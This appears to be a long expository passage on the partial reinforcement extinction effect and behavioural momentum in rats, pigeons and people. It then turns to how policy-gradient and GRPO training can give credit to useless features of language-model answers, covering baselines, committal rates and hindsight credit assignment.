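In many early experiments, the intermittently rewarded animals also got less food overall. *The partial reinforcement extinction effect* (2019) describes four experiments that removed this difference. Rats learned that a cue signalled food. A 10-second cue led to food a third of the time, while a 30-second cue always did, so both brought one reward per 30 seconds of cue. After the food stopped, the rats took about three times as many trials to start responding less to the cue that had led to food a third of the time. In another experiment, the less reliable cue had led to food only a fifth of the time, and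 rats took about five times as many trials. The effect appeared whether each rat experienced both kinds of cue or separate groups got one each.

Gallistel reviews pigeon experiments from the 1970s and 1980s in which a key lit up and food followed, on every trial for some birds and on as few as one trial in ten for others. In this procedure, called autoshaping, the food came whether or not the birds pecked the key. *Reconceptualized Associative Learning* reports that birds fed on one trial in ten took ten times as many trials without food to stop pecking as birds fed on every trial. In both groups, pecking had fallen by half after the birds had missed about 50 expected meals.

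The birds needed about the same number of meals to start pecking whether food came on every trial or on one trial in ten, so they needed about ten times as many trials on the intermittent schedule.

### Four explanations

Mowrer and Jones suggested in 1945 that an animal rewarded intermittently is slow to notice when rewards stop. For a rat that has always had food, the first trial without it is unlike anything in training. A rat fed on a random half of trials has a 1 in 32 chance of going five trials in a row without food while food is still available. If food came on one trial in ten, a run of 33 failures would be about as unlikely. On this view, anything that makes extinction look like training should prolong the behaviour. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* mentions a simulated learner that shows the effect for this reason, because it distinguishes situations by the time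 since its last reward.

Gallistel and Gibbon made this idea quantitative in 2000 by proposing that an animal stops responding once it has missed a certain number of expected rewards. For an animal used to a reward on one trial in two, five unrewarded trials amount to 2.5 missed rewards. For one used to a reward on one trial in ten, 33 unrewarded trials amount to 3.3, so the two runs are nearly the same length by this measure. The rule predicts that the number of trials to extinction will rise in proportion as rewards become rarer, while the number of missed rewards stays constant. The pigeon data fit this prediction well.

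*Inhibitory Stimulus–Response Associations Influence the Partial Reinforcement Extinction Effect* (Seitz, Stolyarova and Blaisdell, 2024) summarises Amsel's frustration theory. According to the theory, an animal becomes frustrated when an expected reward fails to arrive, and the frustration carries over to the next trial. If that trial brings a reward, the animal learns to respond while frustrated. An animal that always gets food never learns this, so when the food stops, its frustration does not prompt it to keep responding.

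Capaldi's sequential theory explains persistence by memory instead of emotion. The animal remembers how the last trial ended, and if a reward follows a failure, the memory of failing becomes a signal to respond. The order of trials should therefore matter as well as their number, because the animal can't learn this from a failure that never comes before a reward. Such a memory is most plausible when trials are close together. *Avian Emotions*, a review of research on birds, notes that when the gaps are seconds or minutes, memory can produce persistence that looks emotional but isn't.

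### Experiments that separate the explanations

Amsel attributes persistence to the animal's frustration, and Capaldi attributes it to the animal's memory of a failure. Either state should affect whatever the animal does next, including its response to a cue that has always led to reward. In 1999 Rescorla mixed reliable and unreliable cues within the same sessions, so trials with reliable cues sometimes came straight after a failure. His pigeons could therefore learn to respond to both kinds of cue while frustrated or remembering failure. They still stopped responding sooner to the reliable cues once rewards ended. Seitz and colleagues cite several replications in rats and consider the result a serious problem for both theories.

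Harris, Kwok and Gottlieb (2019), in *The Partial Reinforcement Extinction Effect Depends on Learning About Nonreinforced Trials*, tested whether the amount of food an animal had been getting affects how long it keeps responding after the food stops. They followed one cue with a single pellet and another with two. The loss of two pellets should be easier to notice than the loss of one, but the rats stopped responding to both cues at about the same speed. In the same experiments, rats did keep responding longer to a cue that had been followed by food half the time than to one that had always been followed by food.

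Harris and colleagues then gave rats a cue, A, on some trials and A together with a second cue, X, on others. When food always followed A but sometimes failed to follow the combination, the rats kept responding longer to the combination after food stopped. When food always followed the combination but sometimes failed to follow A, they persisted equally with both. A rule based only on how often food had followed each would predict longer responding to A in the second case, because A was the less reliable signal. The rats apparently applied what they had learned from A's unrewarded trials to the combination, which contained A.

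The number of trials without food also seems to matter more to rats than the total time without it. In *Mechanisms of the Partial Reinforcement Extinction Effect*, Chan gave intermittently trained rats extra exposure to the cue without food. They no longer kept responding longer than rats rewarded every time if the extra exposure came as more trials, but they still did if it came as the same number of longer trials.

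Chan's other experiments complicate the idea that the animal fails to notice a change. If a change from occasional food to none is hard to notice, a change from none to occasional food should be too. But rats that had first experienced the cue without food learned just as fast as rats that hadn't, whether food then came on every trial or only on some. In another experiment, food became much rarer but never stopped, and the intermittently trained rats still persisted longer.

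Seitz and colleagues offer a newer explanation, in which every unrewarded peck strengthens a separate tendency not to peck. This tendency grows quickly at first and then levels off. A pigeon that has often pecked without getting food already has much of this tendency when rewards stop, so further unrewarded pecks add little. A pigeon that has always got food starts with none, so its first unrewarded pecks have a large effect.

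Researchers used four pigeons to test whether an animal must make unrewarded responses to become persistent. Pecking a key during one coloured cue always brought food, and during two others it brought food on 25% of trials. For one of these unreliable cues, the researchers hid the key on trials without food, so the birds went without food but could not make an unrewarded peck. Amsel's and Capaldi's theories predict persistence for both unreliable cues. After food stopped, the birds persisted only with the unreliable cue for which the key had always been present, which suggests that an animal has to perform the action and fail to become persistent.

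Four birds is a very small sample, and the measure is also a problem. On the first day without food, the pigeons pecked much more than before at the reliable cue and at the cue with the hidden key. Seitz and colleagues measured later pecking as a share of that first day's pecking, so the burst made the decline look steeper. They accept that the burst produced much of their effect and suggest repeating the experiment with a procedure that avoids it.

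Intermittent rewards don't always make behaviour last longer. In *Probability and Rate of Reinforcement in Negative Prediction Error Learning*, Sanderson, Austen and colleagues (2025) gave 16 mice a cue that led to a sugar pellet half the time, and 15 others a cue that lasted twice as long and always led to one. Over six sessions without pellets, both groups stopped responding to the cue at about the same rate. A further experiment, in which 16 mice experienced both kinds of cue, also found no difference. Mice used to getting a pellet every time checked the food tray more often just after the cue ended, which shows that the mice had learned how reliable the cues were.

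*No effect of partial reinforcement on fear extinction learning and memory* reports a similar result with electric shocks. Some mice heard three tones, each paired with a shock, and others heard six tones, half of them paired with a shock. Over three days of tones without shocks, both groups lost their fear at a similar rate. Both mouse studies used the same inbred strain, so their results may not apply to mice in general. They also compared 50% reinforcement with 100%, which should produce a smaller effect than the 20% and 33% used with rats. However, Harris and colleagues did find the effect in rats at 50%.

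None of the four classic explanations accounts for all of these results. In rats and pigeons, the best-supported conclusion is that behaviour persists because the animal has experienced that particular cue or action going unrewarded, and that animals measure this experience in trials. Receiving less food overall does not seem to be enough to make behaviour persist.

### When more reward makes behaviour harder to disrupt

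Research on behavioural momentum appears to support the opposite conclusion. In *Behavioral momentum and the Law of Effect*, Nevin and Grace (2000) compare an animal's behaviour to a moving object, with response rate as its speed and resistance to disruption as its mass. They argue that response rate depends mainly on how reward is tied to the response, while resistance to disruption depends mainly on how much reward the animal has received in that situation.

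In 1974, Nevin trained hungry pigeons to peck a key under two alternating signals. Pecking earned about 60 meals an hour under one signal and 20 under the other. He then disrupted the pecking by giving the birds free food in the breaks between signals. Pecking fell under both signals, but by a smaller proportion under the 60-meal signal. When he stopped the food altogether, pecking again persisted more under the 60-meal signal.

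Even free food can make behaviour last longer after rewards stop. In a 1990 experiment by Nevin, Tota, Torquato and Shull, pigeons earned food by pecking under two signals, and in some conditions they also got free food under one of them. The free food made the birds peck more slowly under that signal, but their pecking declined less there than under the other signal when the experimenters fed them beforehand or stopped the food.

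This could be a problem for the therapies described earlier, in which analysts reduce an unwanted behaviour by giving its usual reward on a timer. Podlesnik and DeLeon (2015) warn that adding other sources of reward could make the behaviour less frequent but also more resistant to change and more likely to return. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* cites clinical evidence of this pattern when therapists reward an alternative behaviour.

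The conflict with the partial reinforcement extinction effect is smaller than it appears, because the experiments varied different things. Nevin's two signals both came with intermittent reward, but at different rates over time. The 2019 rat experiments held that rate constant and varied the share of trials that were rewarded. An animal could therefore become more persistent both when it gets more food per hour and when a smaller share of trials is rewarded.

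On Nevin and Grace's account, stopping the food not only ends the reward but also changes the situation in which the animal learned. This change is much larger for an animal used to food every time than for one used to long gaps, and it disrupts behaviour in addition to the loss of reward. If the disruption is strong enough, it can outweigh the greater resistance that a richer situation would otherwise produce.

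Craig (2017) points out that the experiments behind most of momentum theory all gave animals long training with stable reward rates under alternating signals, so they provide little evidence about how quickly resistance builds up or how it changes when reward rates change.

### How the comparison changes the answer

Researchers can reach different conclusions about persistence from the same animals, depending on whether they count trials or missed rewards. For example, a rat that got food on every trial might give up after 50 trials without it, while a rat that got food on one trial in five might give up after 250. The second rat lasted five times as many trials, but each rat missed 50 rewards it could have expected, so by that count they were equally persistent.

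Momentum researchers usually measure persistence in a third way, as a proportion of the animal's earlier rate. A pigeon that drops from 60 pecks a minute to 30 has kept 50% of its rate, and one that drops from 20 to 12 has kept 60%. The slower bird is more resistant by this measure, although the faster one still pecks more than twice as often.

Repeated testing can also change which reward schedule produces more persistent behaviour. In a 1985 experiment that Seitz and colleagues describe, Nevin put pigeons through repeated cycles of training and extinction with two keys, one that rewarded every peck and one that gave a reward about every 30 seconds. Over the first few days, pecking on the intermittent key lasted slightly longer relative to its starting rate. By days 75 to 125 the difference had reversed, as momentum theory predicts. Most extinction experiments test each animal only once,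 so they would not reveal a reversal like this.

Results also depend on whether the same individuals experience both continuous and intermittent reward. Hochman and Erev (2013), in *The partial-reinforcement extinction effect and the contingent-sampling hypothesis*, note that most early demonstrations compared separate groups, and that most laboratory studies in which each subject experienced both schedules found that intermittent reward made performance worse. Rescorla's pigeons and the 2019 rats are exceptions, so design alone doesn't determine the result. *Isolated effects of number of acquisition trials on extinction* also reports that more training trials sometimes speed up extinction when researchers compare groups, but slow it down when they compare cues within the same animal.

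Hochman and Erev asked whether persistence after reward stops makes up for weaker learning beforehand. They had 24 students choose repeatedly between two buttons, and made one button more attractive by rewarding it either every time or only sometimes. The occasional rewards were larger, so both schedules paid the same in total. Students on the occasional schedule chose the promoted button more often after its rewards ended, but they had chosen it less often during training, by a much larger margin. In a second experiment, occasional rewards did more good than harm overall only when the other button was relatively unattractive.

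Field studies have mostly found the same disadvantage of intermittent rewards. In one study that Hochman and Erev cite, tree planters produced less on intermittent bonuses than on regular ones. A reward schedule that makes a habit last longer may therefore also make people slower to take it up.

### What carries over to superstitions

Most of the habits in this research were useful while reward lasted. The pigeons in Nevin's experiments earned food by pecking, and students earned money by choosing the promoted button. Applying the findings to superstitions therefore requires an inference, which is smaller for some experiments than for others.

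The closest evidence on superstition comes from the autoshaped pigeons, whose pecks never produced food. The rarer food had been, the longer the birds took to stop pecking, in exact proportion. The rats in the 2019 experiments did not have to earn their food either. So intermittent reward can prolong an action that never had any effect. But the lit key did signal food, and pigeons eat by pecking. Neither would support a habit that began as a pure coincidence, so intermittent reward might affect such a habit differently.

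Skinner's hopping bird is the most direct evidence on that kind of habit, if he was right that the hop began by coincidence. At about 15 hops a meal, 10,000 hops means that the bird missed several hundred meals before it stopped, compared with about 50 for the autoshaped pigeons. Those figures aren't strictly comparable, because Skinner waited until hopping had almost ceased, while the autoshaping researchers waited until pecking had halved. His bird may also have hopped faster than the others, which would lower the number of missed meals. Even so, the habit lasted a long time. In other experiments, where a signal for food appeared about once a minute, Skinner noticed pigeons turning, twisting or flapping their wings, but wrote that many of these habits were short-lived.

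The bird's record also doesn't show that it hopped because food had happened to follow a hop. Food may bring out hopping in pigeons anyway, and such a movement would fade without food and return with it, as the movements at the wall did in Timberlake and Lucas's experiments. The hopping returned after a meal that probably didn't follow a hop, which fits this explanation at least as well as Skinner's.

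A better test would start all the birds on food every 15 seconds, since longer intervals establish superstitious habits poorly. Once each bird had a habit, the experimenter would lengthen the interval to a minute or two for half of them, as Skinner did with two of his birds, and then stop the food for all. If the birds on the longer interval repeated their habits more times before quitting, but quit after no more missed meals than the others, superstitions would follow the same rule as autoshaped pecking.

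The reward for a useless habit often continues. When experimenters began giving food for free that pecking had previously earned, pecking usually declined, so a habit can fade even while rewards continue. Momentum research suggests that free food could make the remaining pecking more persistent if all food later stops. However, pecking still earned some of the food in the 1990 experiment, so the result may not hold for an action that earns nothing.

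Extinction experiments can't show how long accompanying behaviour would last, because the continuing success of the action beside it may maintain it. The people who pressed the useless button in Catania and Cutts's experiment were still earning rewards from the other button, so they had no missing rewards to notice or be frustrated by.

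## How a learning rule can strengthen an action that does nothing

Animals and people bring instincts and expectations to an experiment, which makes it hard to say whether coincidence alone gave them a habit. A learning rule is only a formula, so one can calculate how free reward affects it. The simplest case has two actions, A and B, that earn the same reward. If past rewards lead a learner to prefer one, the preference is a superstition, because the choice doesn't affect the reward.

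### A rule that drifts until it settles

The survey *Reinforcement Learning* describes an early rule of this kind, called linear reward-inaction, which also appears in mathematical psychology. The learner has a probability p of choosing A. A reward moves the probability of the chosen action a fixed fraction of the way towards 1, and a choice without reward changes nothing:

- after a rewarded A, p becomes p + α(1 − p)
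- after a rewarded B, p becomes p − αp

Here α is the step size. Suppose p starts at 0.5, α is 0.2 and every choice earns a reward. If the learner happens to choose A three times in a row, the formula raises p to 0.6, then 0.68, then 0.744. B would have earned just as much, but the learner now chooses A about three times in four, so the next reward will probably follow A as well.

This resembles the feedback loop in Skinner's explanation of his pigeons, except that on average it doesn't push in either direction. At p = 0.744, another A would add only 0.051 to p, while a B would subtract 0.149. A is more likely but has less effect, and the two cancel exactly:

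expected change = p × α(1 − p) − (1 − p) × αp = 0

Although the average change is zero, p doesn't stay at 0.5, because every choice still moves it. The movement dies out only near 0 or 1, where the learner has practically stopped choosing one of the actions, so p wanders until it settles at one end. Across many such learners the average of p stays at 0.5, so half of them must end up on A and half on B. Each action's chance of becoming the permanent habit equals its starting probability, so if the learners had started at 0.7, 70% would end up on A.

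The learner can settle on one action quickly. The quantity p(1 − p), which measures how undecided it is, shrinks on average by a fraction α² with each reward. With a step size α of 0.2, that is 4%, so the quantity halves about every 17 rewards. With a step size of 0.02, halving takes about 1,700 rewards. At the larger step size, roughly one learner in ten repeats its first choice forever.

The same thing can happen when one action really is better. According to the survey, the rule always ends up fixed on a single action, sometimes the wrong one, although a small enough step makes this mistake as unlikely as one wants.

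### Frequent and rare free reward

Language models use a softmax policy, which gives each possible action a score and converts the scores into probabilities. With two actions, only the difference between their scores matters. Call it θ, so that p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The basic policy gradient rule, known as REINFORCE, changes θ after every choice:

- after A, θ changes by η(r − b)(1 − p)
- after B, θ changes by −η(r − b)p

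Here r is the reward, b the baseline and η the step size. Now let a reward of 1 arrive with probability q, whatever the learner does. The average push on θ is again zero, for any fixed baseline. The variance of the push, which determines how fast θ wanders, is η²p(1 − p) multiplied by the average of (r − b)². That last factor is q if there is no baseline, and q(1 − q) if the baseline equals q:

| Chance of free reward | No baseline | Baseline equal to that chance |
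|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0475 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.0475 |

Without a baseline, frequent free reward produces 19 times as much variance per choice as rare free reward, so a false preference forms faster when free reward is common. Skinner saw the same pattern when he compared short and long intervals between meals. This rule changes θ only when a reward arrives, so a single reward has the same effect at either rate, and rare reward slows the drift only because there are fewer rewards.

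With a baseline, preferences drift equally fast when the reward probability q is 0.05 and when it is 0.95, and they drift fastest when it is 0.5. However, the preferences form differently at the two extremes. At q = 0.05, each reward strengthens the latest action with a weight of 0.95, while each missing reward weakens it with a weight of only 0.05. At q = 0.95, the weights are reversed, so the learner forms its preference mainly by moving away from actions that went unrewarded. If reward arrives every time and the baseline is 1, the preferences don't change.

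So even in a two-action problem, the effect of a low reward rate on superstition depends on whether the learning rule uses a baseline. A low rate slows the drift if there is no baseline, but if there is one, the drift is the same at a low rate as at the equally lopsided high rate (10% and 90%, for example).

The softmax rule also moves more slowly than the linear one. Starting from even odds, with a step of 0.2 and no baseline, three rewarded choices of A raise p only to 0.525, 0.549 and 0.571. When both actions give the same reward, the rule never settles permanently. θ follows a fair random walk with steps of limited size, and such a walk must either converge to some value or swing without limit in both directions. It can't converge, because the steps don't shrink toward zero near any finite θ. In theory, then, the learner keeps switching between near-certainty about A and near-certainty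 about B, and the time between switches tends to grow. A real training run would show only a small part of this, which could easily look like a fixed habit.

### Low baselines and self-confirming choices

Researchers had mostly valued baselines for reducing the variance of updates. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, showed that a baseline also affects which action a learner settles on. If the baseline is lower than every reward, the reward minus the baseline, r − b, is always positive, so taking any action makes the learner more likely to take it again, even if the action was poor. Each repetition raises the probability further. They call this committal behaviour. A high baseline makes r − b negative for most choices, so the learner usually becomes less likely to repeat the action it just took.

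To rule out variance as the explanation, one experiment compared two baselines that give updates of equal variance. The learner had three actions worth 1, 0.7 and 0, and at first chose the one worth 0 most of the time. With the higher baseline, all 15 plotted runs reached the best action. With the lower baseline, some runs ended on the action worth 0.7.

Their simplest example has two actions, or arms. One always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0. They set the baseline at −1 and ran the learner 100 times for 200 steps at each of three step sizes. It got stuck on the worse arm in 5%, 14% and 22% of runs, from the smallest step size to the largest. Since only the difference between reward and baseline matters, a baseline of −1 is equivalent to having no baseline and adding 1 to every reward. The better arm then gives 2 and the worse arm gives 1, and the learner can get stuck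 because this extra point reinforces the worse arm each time it is chosen.

Chung and colleagues also proved that the learner can choose the worse arm forever with a probability above zero. Their Proposition 1 holds under these conditions:

- the arms pay exactly 1 and 0
- the baseline is fixed and below 0
- the step size is fixed
- the learner uses the natural policy gradient and samples from its own current policy

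The natural policy gradient rescales each update by how strongly the parameters affect the policy's probabilities. For a softmax policy, this divides the push by the probability of the chosen action. With small steps and no baseline, it matches the linear rule above.

They give a formula for the minimum chance of getting stuck in this way. For a learner that starts with a 27% chance of choosing the better arm and has a baseline of −1, the chance is at least 1% with a step of 0.1 and at least 38% with a step of 0.5.

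Any fixed baseline between 0 and 1 solves the problem in this example, because choosing either arm then pushes the learner towards the better one. A low baseline also had an effect in longer tasks. In a grid of four rooms with goals worth 0.3, 0.6 and 1, agents with lower baselines lost variety in their behaviour sooner and got stuck more often. With the lowest baseline, the agent settled on a policy that couldn't reach any goal within the time limit.

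### Which rules can lock in

In *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) turned this observation into a general test. They considered how fast a learner's probability of choosing any other action falls when it is forced to choose the same action every time. If that probability falls in proportion to 1/t^κ after t choices, κ is the learning rule's committal rate for the forced action. If it falls exponentially, the rate is infinite.

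A rate above 1 for an inferior action is dangerous because a learner choosing freely may then repeat that action forever. The chance of this is the product of the action's probabilities at each step, which stays above zero only if the probabilities of doing something else add up to a finite total. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so if the probabilities of doing something else shrink at that speed, the learner is certain to try another action eventually. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65, so if they shrink that fast, the learner may never try one.

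| Rule | Committal rate | Can it lock in on a worse action? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax policy gradient | 1 | No |
| Natural policy gradient, no baseline | Infinite | Yes |
| Normalised policy gradient, which rescales every update to the same length | Infinite | Yes |

The plain rule is safe because its update includes the factor 1 − p, which shrinks as the action's probability p approaches 1. The natural gradient removes that factor, so the hundredth repetition raises the action's score about as much as the tenth.

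Mei and colleagues show that if a rule commits equally fast to the best action and to some worse one, it can't both be guaranteed to find the best action and approach it faster than 1/t. They consider popular methods such as PPO, which GRPO modifies, to be close relatives of the natural gradient, and suggest that this tradeoff is why such methods can give very different results from different random starts. As a remedy, they propose running several copies and keeping the best.

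These theorems assume that rewards are positive and that each action's reward never varies, which Mei and colleagues call a significant limitation. *Small steps no more* (2025) allows noisy rewards. It proves that the plain softmax rule never ends up choosing one action forever, whatever its constant step size, and that it converges to the best action. But the second result requires that no two actions have the same average reward, which excludes the case in which a preference would be a superstition. The first result also allows the rule to keep choosing one action for a very long time. Chung and colleagues found that the plain rule with a negative baseline could stay near a worse action in practice, even though it was guaranteed to leave eventually.

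The standard baseline is the average reward the policy currently earns. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that using it removes the danger even for the natural gradient, provided the step sizes are suitably chosen. The paper concludes that the baseline helps by making updates less aggressive rather than by reducing their variance, which is unbounded with or without it. As the learner settles on an action, the baseline approaches that action's own reward, so repeating the action no longer strengthens it.

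GRPO's baseline, the average reward of the group, works in much the same way. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so sixteen identical answers produce no net update, even if a faulty grader scores them differently. A useless sentence that appears in all sixteen answers also gets roughly no net update. It can become more likely only in groups where some answers contain it, others don't, and their rewards differ.

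### One lucky answer among sixteen

Suppose a model writes sixteen answers to a hard problem and only one is right. The average reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation 0.242, so the right answer has an advantage of 0.9375/0.242, or about 3.87. This matches the general formula in *SPPO* (2026), where a success has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) if a share p of the group succeeds, which here is √15.

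| Right answers out of 16 | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |

Some programs use the sample standard deviation, which is slightly larger. The formula in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) then gives a lone success a value of 3.75.

Every token of the lone success gets the same 3.87, including digressions and odd turns of phrase. A useless phrase might appear in a quarter of all answers, right or wrong. In one such group out of four, the successful answer contains the phrase, which gets a net push of about +2.9 after subtracting the penalties from failed answers that also contain it. In the other three groups, it gets only the penalties, about −0.97. These pushes average to zero, but a model that has seen only a few groups may have had one large upward push and little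 to offset it.

In any group with both right and wrong answers, the squared advantages add up to sixteen, so the random push on a phrase unrelated to reward has the same variance whether one answer succeeded or eight did. But a lone success weakens the useful part of the update. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that a group's update equals the average gradient of its right answers minus that of its wrong ones, multiplied by the standard deviation of the rewards. (An answer's gradient is the change to the model that would make the answer more likely.) That multiplier is 0.24 for a lone success and 0.5 for an even split. By this calculation, a lone success gives about half as much push towards whatever really distinguishes right answers as an even split does.

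Groups with only one success are also uncommon when success is very rare. If a model solves a problem once in 200 attempts, about 92% of groups of sixteen attempts contain no success and leave the model unchanged.

According to *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026), the size of the update for a token is proportional to one minus its probability, so the least likely tokens get the largest updates. The factor is 0.1 for a token that the model would have written 90% of the time and 0.99 for one that it would have written 1% of the time. An unusual word in an answer that was rewarded by luck therefore gets an update about ten times as large as a predictable word does.

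Lou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens*, looked for undeserved credit in real training. They had Claude Opus 5.5 mark local errors in successful answers that a small Qwen model wrote during its first 50 GRPO updates. Claude marked between 1,942 and 3,119 tokens at each checkpoint in the answers they analysed. Each marked token received the same positive credit as the sound reasoning around it. This shows that superstition had an opportunity to develop, but not that the credit made any particular error more common.

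They also ran a simulation in which they knew which actions were good. Giving each step credit for its own reward worked better than sharing one score across the whole sequence, and the gap widened with longer sequences, fewer good actions and smaller groups. For language models, they reduced the positive credit given to tokens that were surprising in context, which raised the small model's average score on eight benchmarks from 28.6% to 31.8%. Undeserved credit may well have been limiting the model's performance, although the method affects all surprising tokens, not only useless ones.

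### When a common habit has a head start

The drift described so far has no preferred direction, but it gains one when the learner chooses among several equally good answers and can also get the problem wrong. For the plain softmax rule, the average push on an answer's score is its probability multiplied by how far its reward exceeds the average. Suppose a model gives a right answer with a useless sentence 30% of the time, the same answer without the sentence 10% of the time, and a wrong answer otherwise. The average reward is 0.4, so the first version gets a push of 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 and the second gets 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. The more common version's lead therefore grows, even though both versions are equally right.

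*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) derived this effect for GRPO and tested it on a small softmax policy with three correct outputs. The output that was most likely at the start came to dominate. When all outputs started equally likely, chance differences in sampling gave one of the correct ones a lead, and training amplified that lead until the policy produced almost only that output. An output that falls far enough behind has little chance of recovering, because the model seldom produces it. With groups of sixteen samples, an output with a probability of 0.001 appears in only about 1.6% of groups.

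*The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. It assumes that GRPO favors no correct solution over another, and finds that noise from finite batches makes the policy drift until it settles on one or a few of them.

These models treat a whole answer as a single choice, and this assumption strongly affects their results for accompanying behaviour. If a language model's choice to write the useless sentence were separate from its choice of how to solve the problem, and the sentence were equally common in right and wrong answers, the average push on it would again be zero. Real language models write one token at a time and use the same parameters for everything, so they probably fall between these two cases. Training experiments are needed to measure the size of any head start.

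### What averages accidents out

Accidental pushes point in random directions, so they partly cancel when training combines many of them. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) compares the remaining noise to genetic drift, in which a gene that makes no difference to survival spreads or disappears by chance. In GRPO, the noise is proportional to the step size and inversely proportional to the square root of the group size, so quadrupling the number of answers per prompt halves it.

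When two actions are equally rewarding, more samples and smaller steps slow the drift toward one of them but don't stop it. With coin-toss rewards, a baseline of one half and a step of 0.01, a softmax learner that starts at even odds will typically favor one action by about 56% to 44% after 10,000 single choices. A step ten times larger would move it much further. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) prove in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that GRPO's advantages are also symmetric around zero under coin-toss rewards, though GRPO's limit on how far the policy may move complicates their effect.

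Few useless actions are completely harmless, however. A superfluous sentence might occasionally distract the model or use up space it needs. Suppose that, in the same coin-toss setting, writing the sentence lowers the expected reward by 0.01. This produces a steady push against the sentence that grows in proportion to the number of choices, while the accidental pushes grow only with its square root. For a learner near even odds, the two become equal after about 10,000 choices. Chance can easily hide the effect of the lower reward before then, but that effect increasingly dominates afterwards. If the sentence lowered the expected reward by 0.1, the two would become equal after only about 100 choices.

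Sampling widely helps with a different problem, getting stuck on a worse action. Chung and colleagues proved that the natural policy gradient finds the best action with any bounded baseline if the learner keeps trying every action often enough and corrects its updates for the extra sampling. The minimum probability of trying an action may fall over time, but it must do so more slowly than 1/√t. Their proof requires a single best action. If two actions tie, continuing to try both does not push the learner back toward even odds, because the rewards provide no evidence against its preference.

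Developers can penalise the model for moving away from its starting policy. In a problem with several equally good actions and one bad one, *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) finds that REINFORCE with this penalty keeps the good actions in their original proportions. This works against new superstitions but also preserves any the model already has. If a model wrote a useless sentence in a third of its right answers before training, the penalty would keep that share at about a third.

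## What theory predicts for sparse feedback and for unlearning

A learner with two equally good actions can form only one kind of false preference, but a language model could form many. A long answer contains thousands of phrases, steps and layout quirks, any of which might happen to accompany success.

Suppose a model's answers vary in 1,000 features that don't affect the reward, and each feature appears in a random half of all answers. A given feature then has a 1 in 32 chance of appearing in all of the first five rewarded answers, so about 31 of these irrelevant features will have appeared in every one. After ten rewarded answers only about one will have, and after twenty almost certainly none. These numbers are calculated rather than measured in an experiment, and they assume the features are independent. Real features tend to occur together (a model that writes headings probably writes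 bullet points too), so the coincidences would come in clusters.

In the two-action problem without a baseline, rare free reward slowed the drift towards a habit because it produced fewer updates. Here the reward is real, but when it is rare, the learner has too little evidence to work out which of many features earned it.

### What failures and step scores add

Unrewarded answers can shorten the list of features that might have caused the reward. If the right action always brings reward, a feature that appears in a failed answer can't be the right action. Each failure then halves the list, as each success does, so five successes and five failures leave about one candidate out of 1,000.

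Few real actions guarantee success, though. A model can choose the right method and then make an arithmetic mistake, so the right method appears in failures too. The learner has to compare how often a feature appears in successes and in failures. The smaller group limits the precision of that comparison, so extra failures soon stop helping a model that rarely succeeds. With five successes and five failures, the two rates for a useless feature typically differ by about 32 percentage points by chance. Adding 190 failures would reduce that gap only to about 23 points, whereas 100 successes and 100 failures would reduce it to 7.

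Suppose the answer is divided into 20 steps with 50 useless features each, and a grader scores every step separately. A quirk in step 12 can't have influenced the score for step 3, so each score has 50 useless features as possible causes instead of 1,000. After five rewards per step, an average of 1.6 of them remain for each step. That adds up to about 31 over the 20 steps, the same as when one score covers the whole answer, so having fewer possible causes per score is not the main benefit.

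The main benefit of scoring each step is that rewards come sooner. If the model gets each step right 80% of the time and needs all 20, only about 1.2% of its answers succeed, and five successes take about 430 answers. With step scores, a typical step has earned eight rewards after ten answers. If every step has eight, about four useless features in the whole answer still have a perfect record. This calculation assumes that a step's credit depends on that step alone. If the training program also credits a step with the scores of later ones, as the *DeepSeekMath* version does, quirks in early steps can again get credit for later rewards they didn't cause.

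### Asking whether the action changed the outcome

Rats can distinguish a cue that predicts shocks from one that merely coincides with them. *Reconceptualized Associative Learning* analyses an experiment by Rescorla in which two groups of rats heard two-minute tones about 18 minutes apart. One group received shocks only during the tones, at a rate of about one per four minutes of tone. The other received shocks at that rate all the time, so it had just as many during the tones. The first group learned to fear the tone, while the second feared the chamber but not the tone.

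The article explains this by dividing the shock rate between the chamber and the tone. The rate during the tone is the chamber's share plus the tone's share. The overall rate is the chamber's share plus a tenth of the tone's, because the tone was on for a tenth of the time. For the second group, both rates were 0.25 shocks a minute, so the tone's share must be zero.

Ordinary policy gradient methods make no such comparison within an episode. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) describes the principle behind these methods as *post hoc ergo propter hoc*: an action gets credit for whatever comes after it. Useless actions receive no credit on average, but only because many accidental updates in opposite directions cancel out.

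Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, proposed looking backwards from the result. Their learner estimates how likely it was to have taken an action, given how the episode ended. The action's advantage is then the average, over episodes in which the learner took it, of

(1 − π/h) × Z

Here Z is the total reward that followed, π is the probability that the policy gives the action at that point, and h is the probability that the learner took the action, given that it ended up with reward Z. Some invented numbers show how this works for right answers, which earn a reward of 1:

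| | Share of all answers (π) | Share of right answers (h) | Credit in a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useless sentence | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Helpful check | 0.20 | 0.50 | +0.6 |
| Distracting remark | 0.40 | 0.25 | −0.6 |

The useless sentence gets zero credit in every right answer, so there are no accidental pushes to cancel out. The method also doesn't favour recent actions. Harutyunyan and colleagues tested it on a task in which the first choice decided the final reward and random rewards came in between. A version that assigned credit based on the states the agent later reached handled this noise best. The version in the formula did about as well as an ordinary method, because it had to learn the distribution of the noisy rewards.

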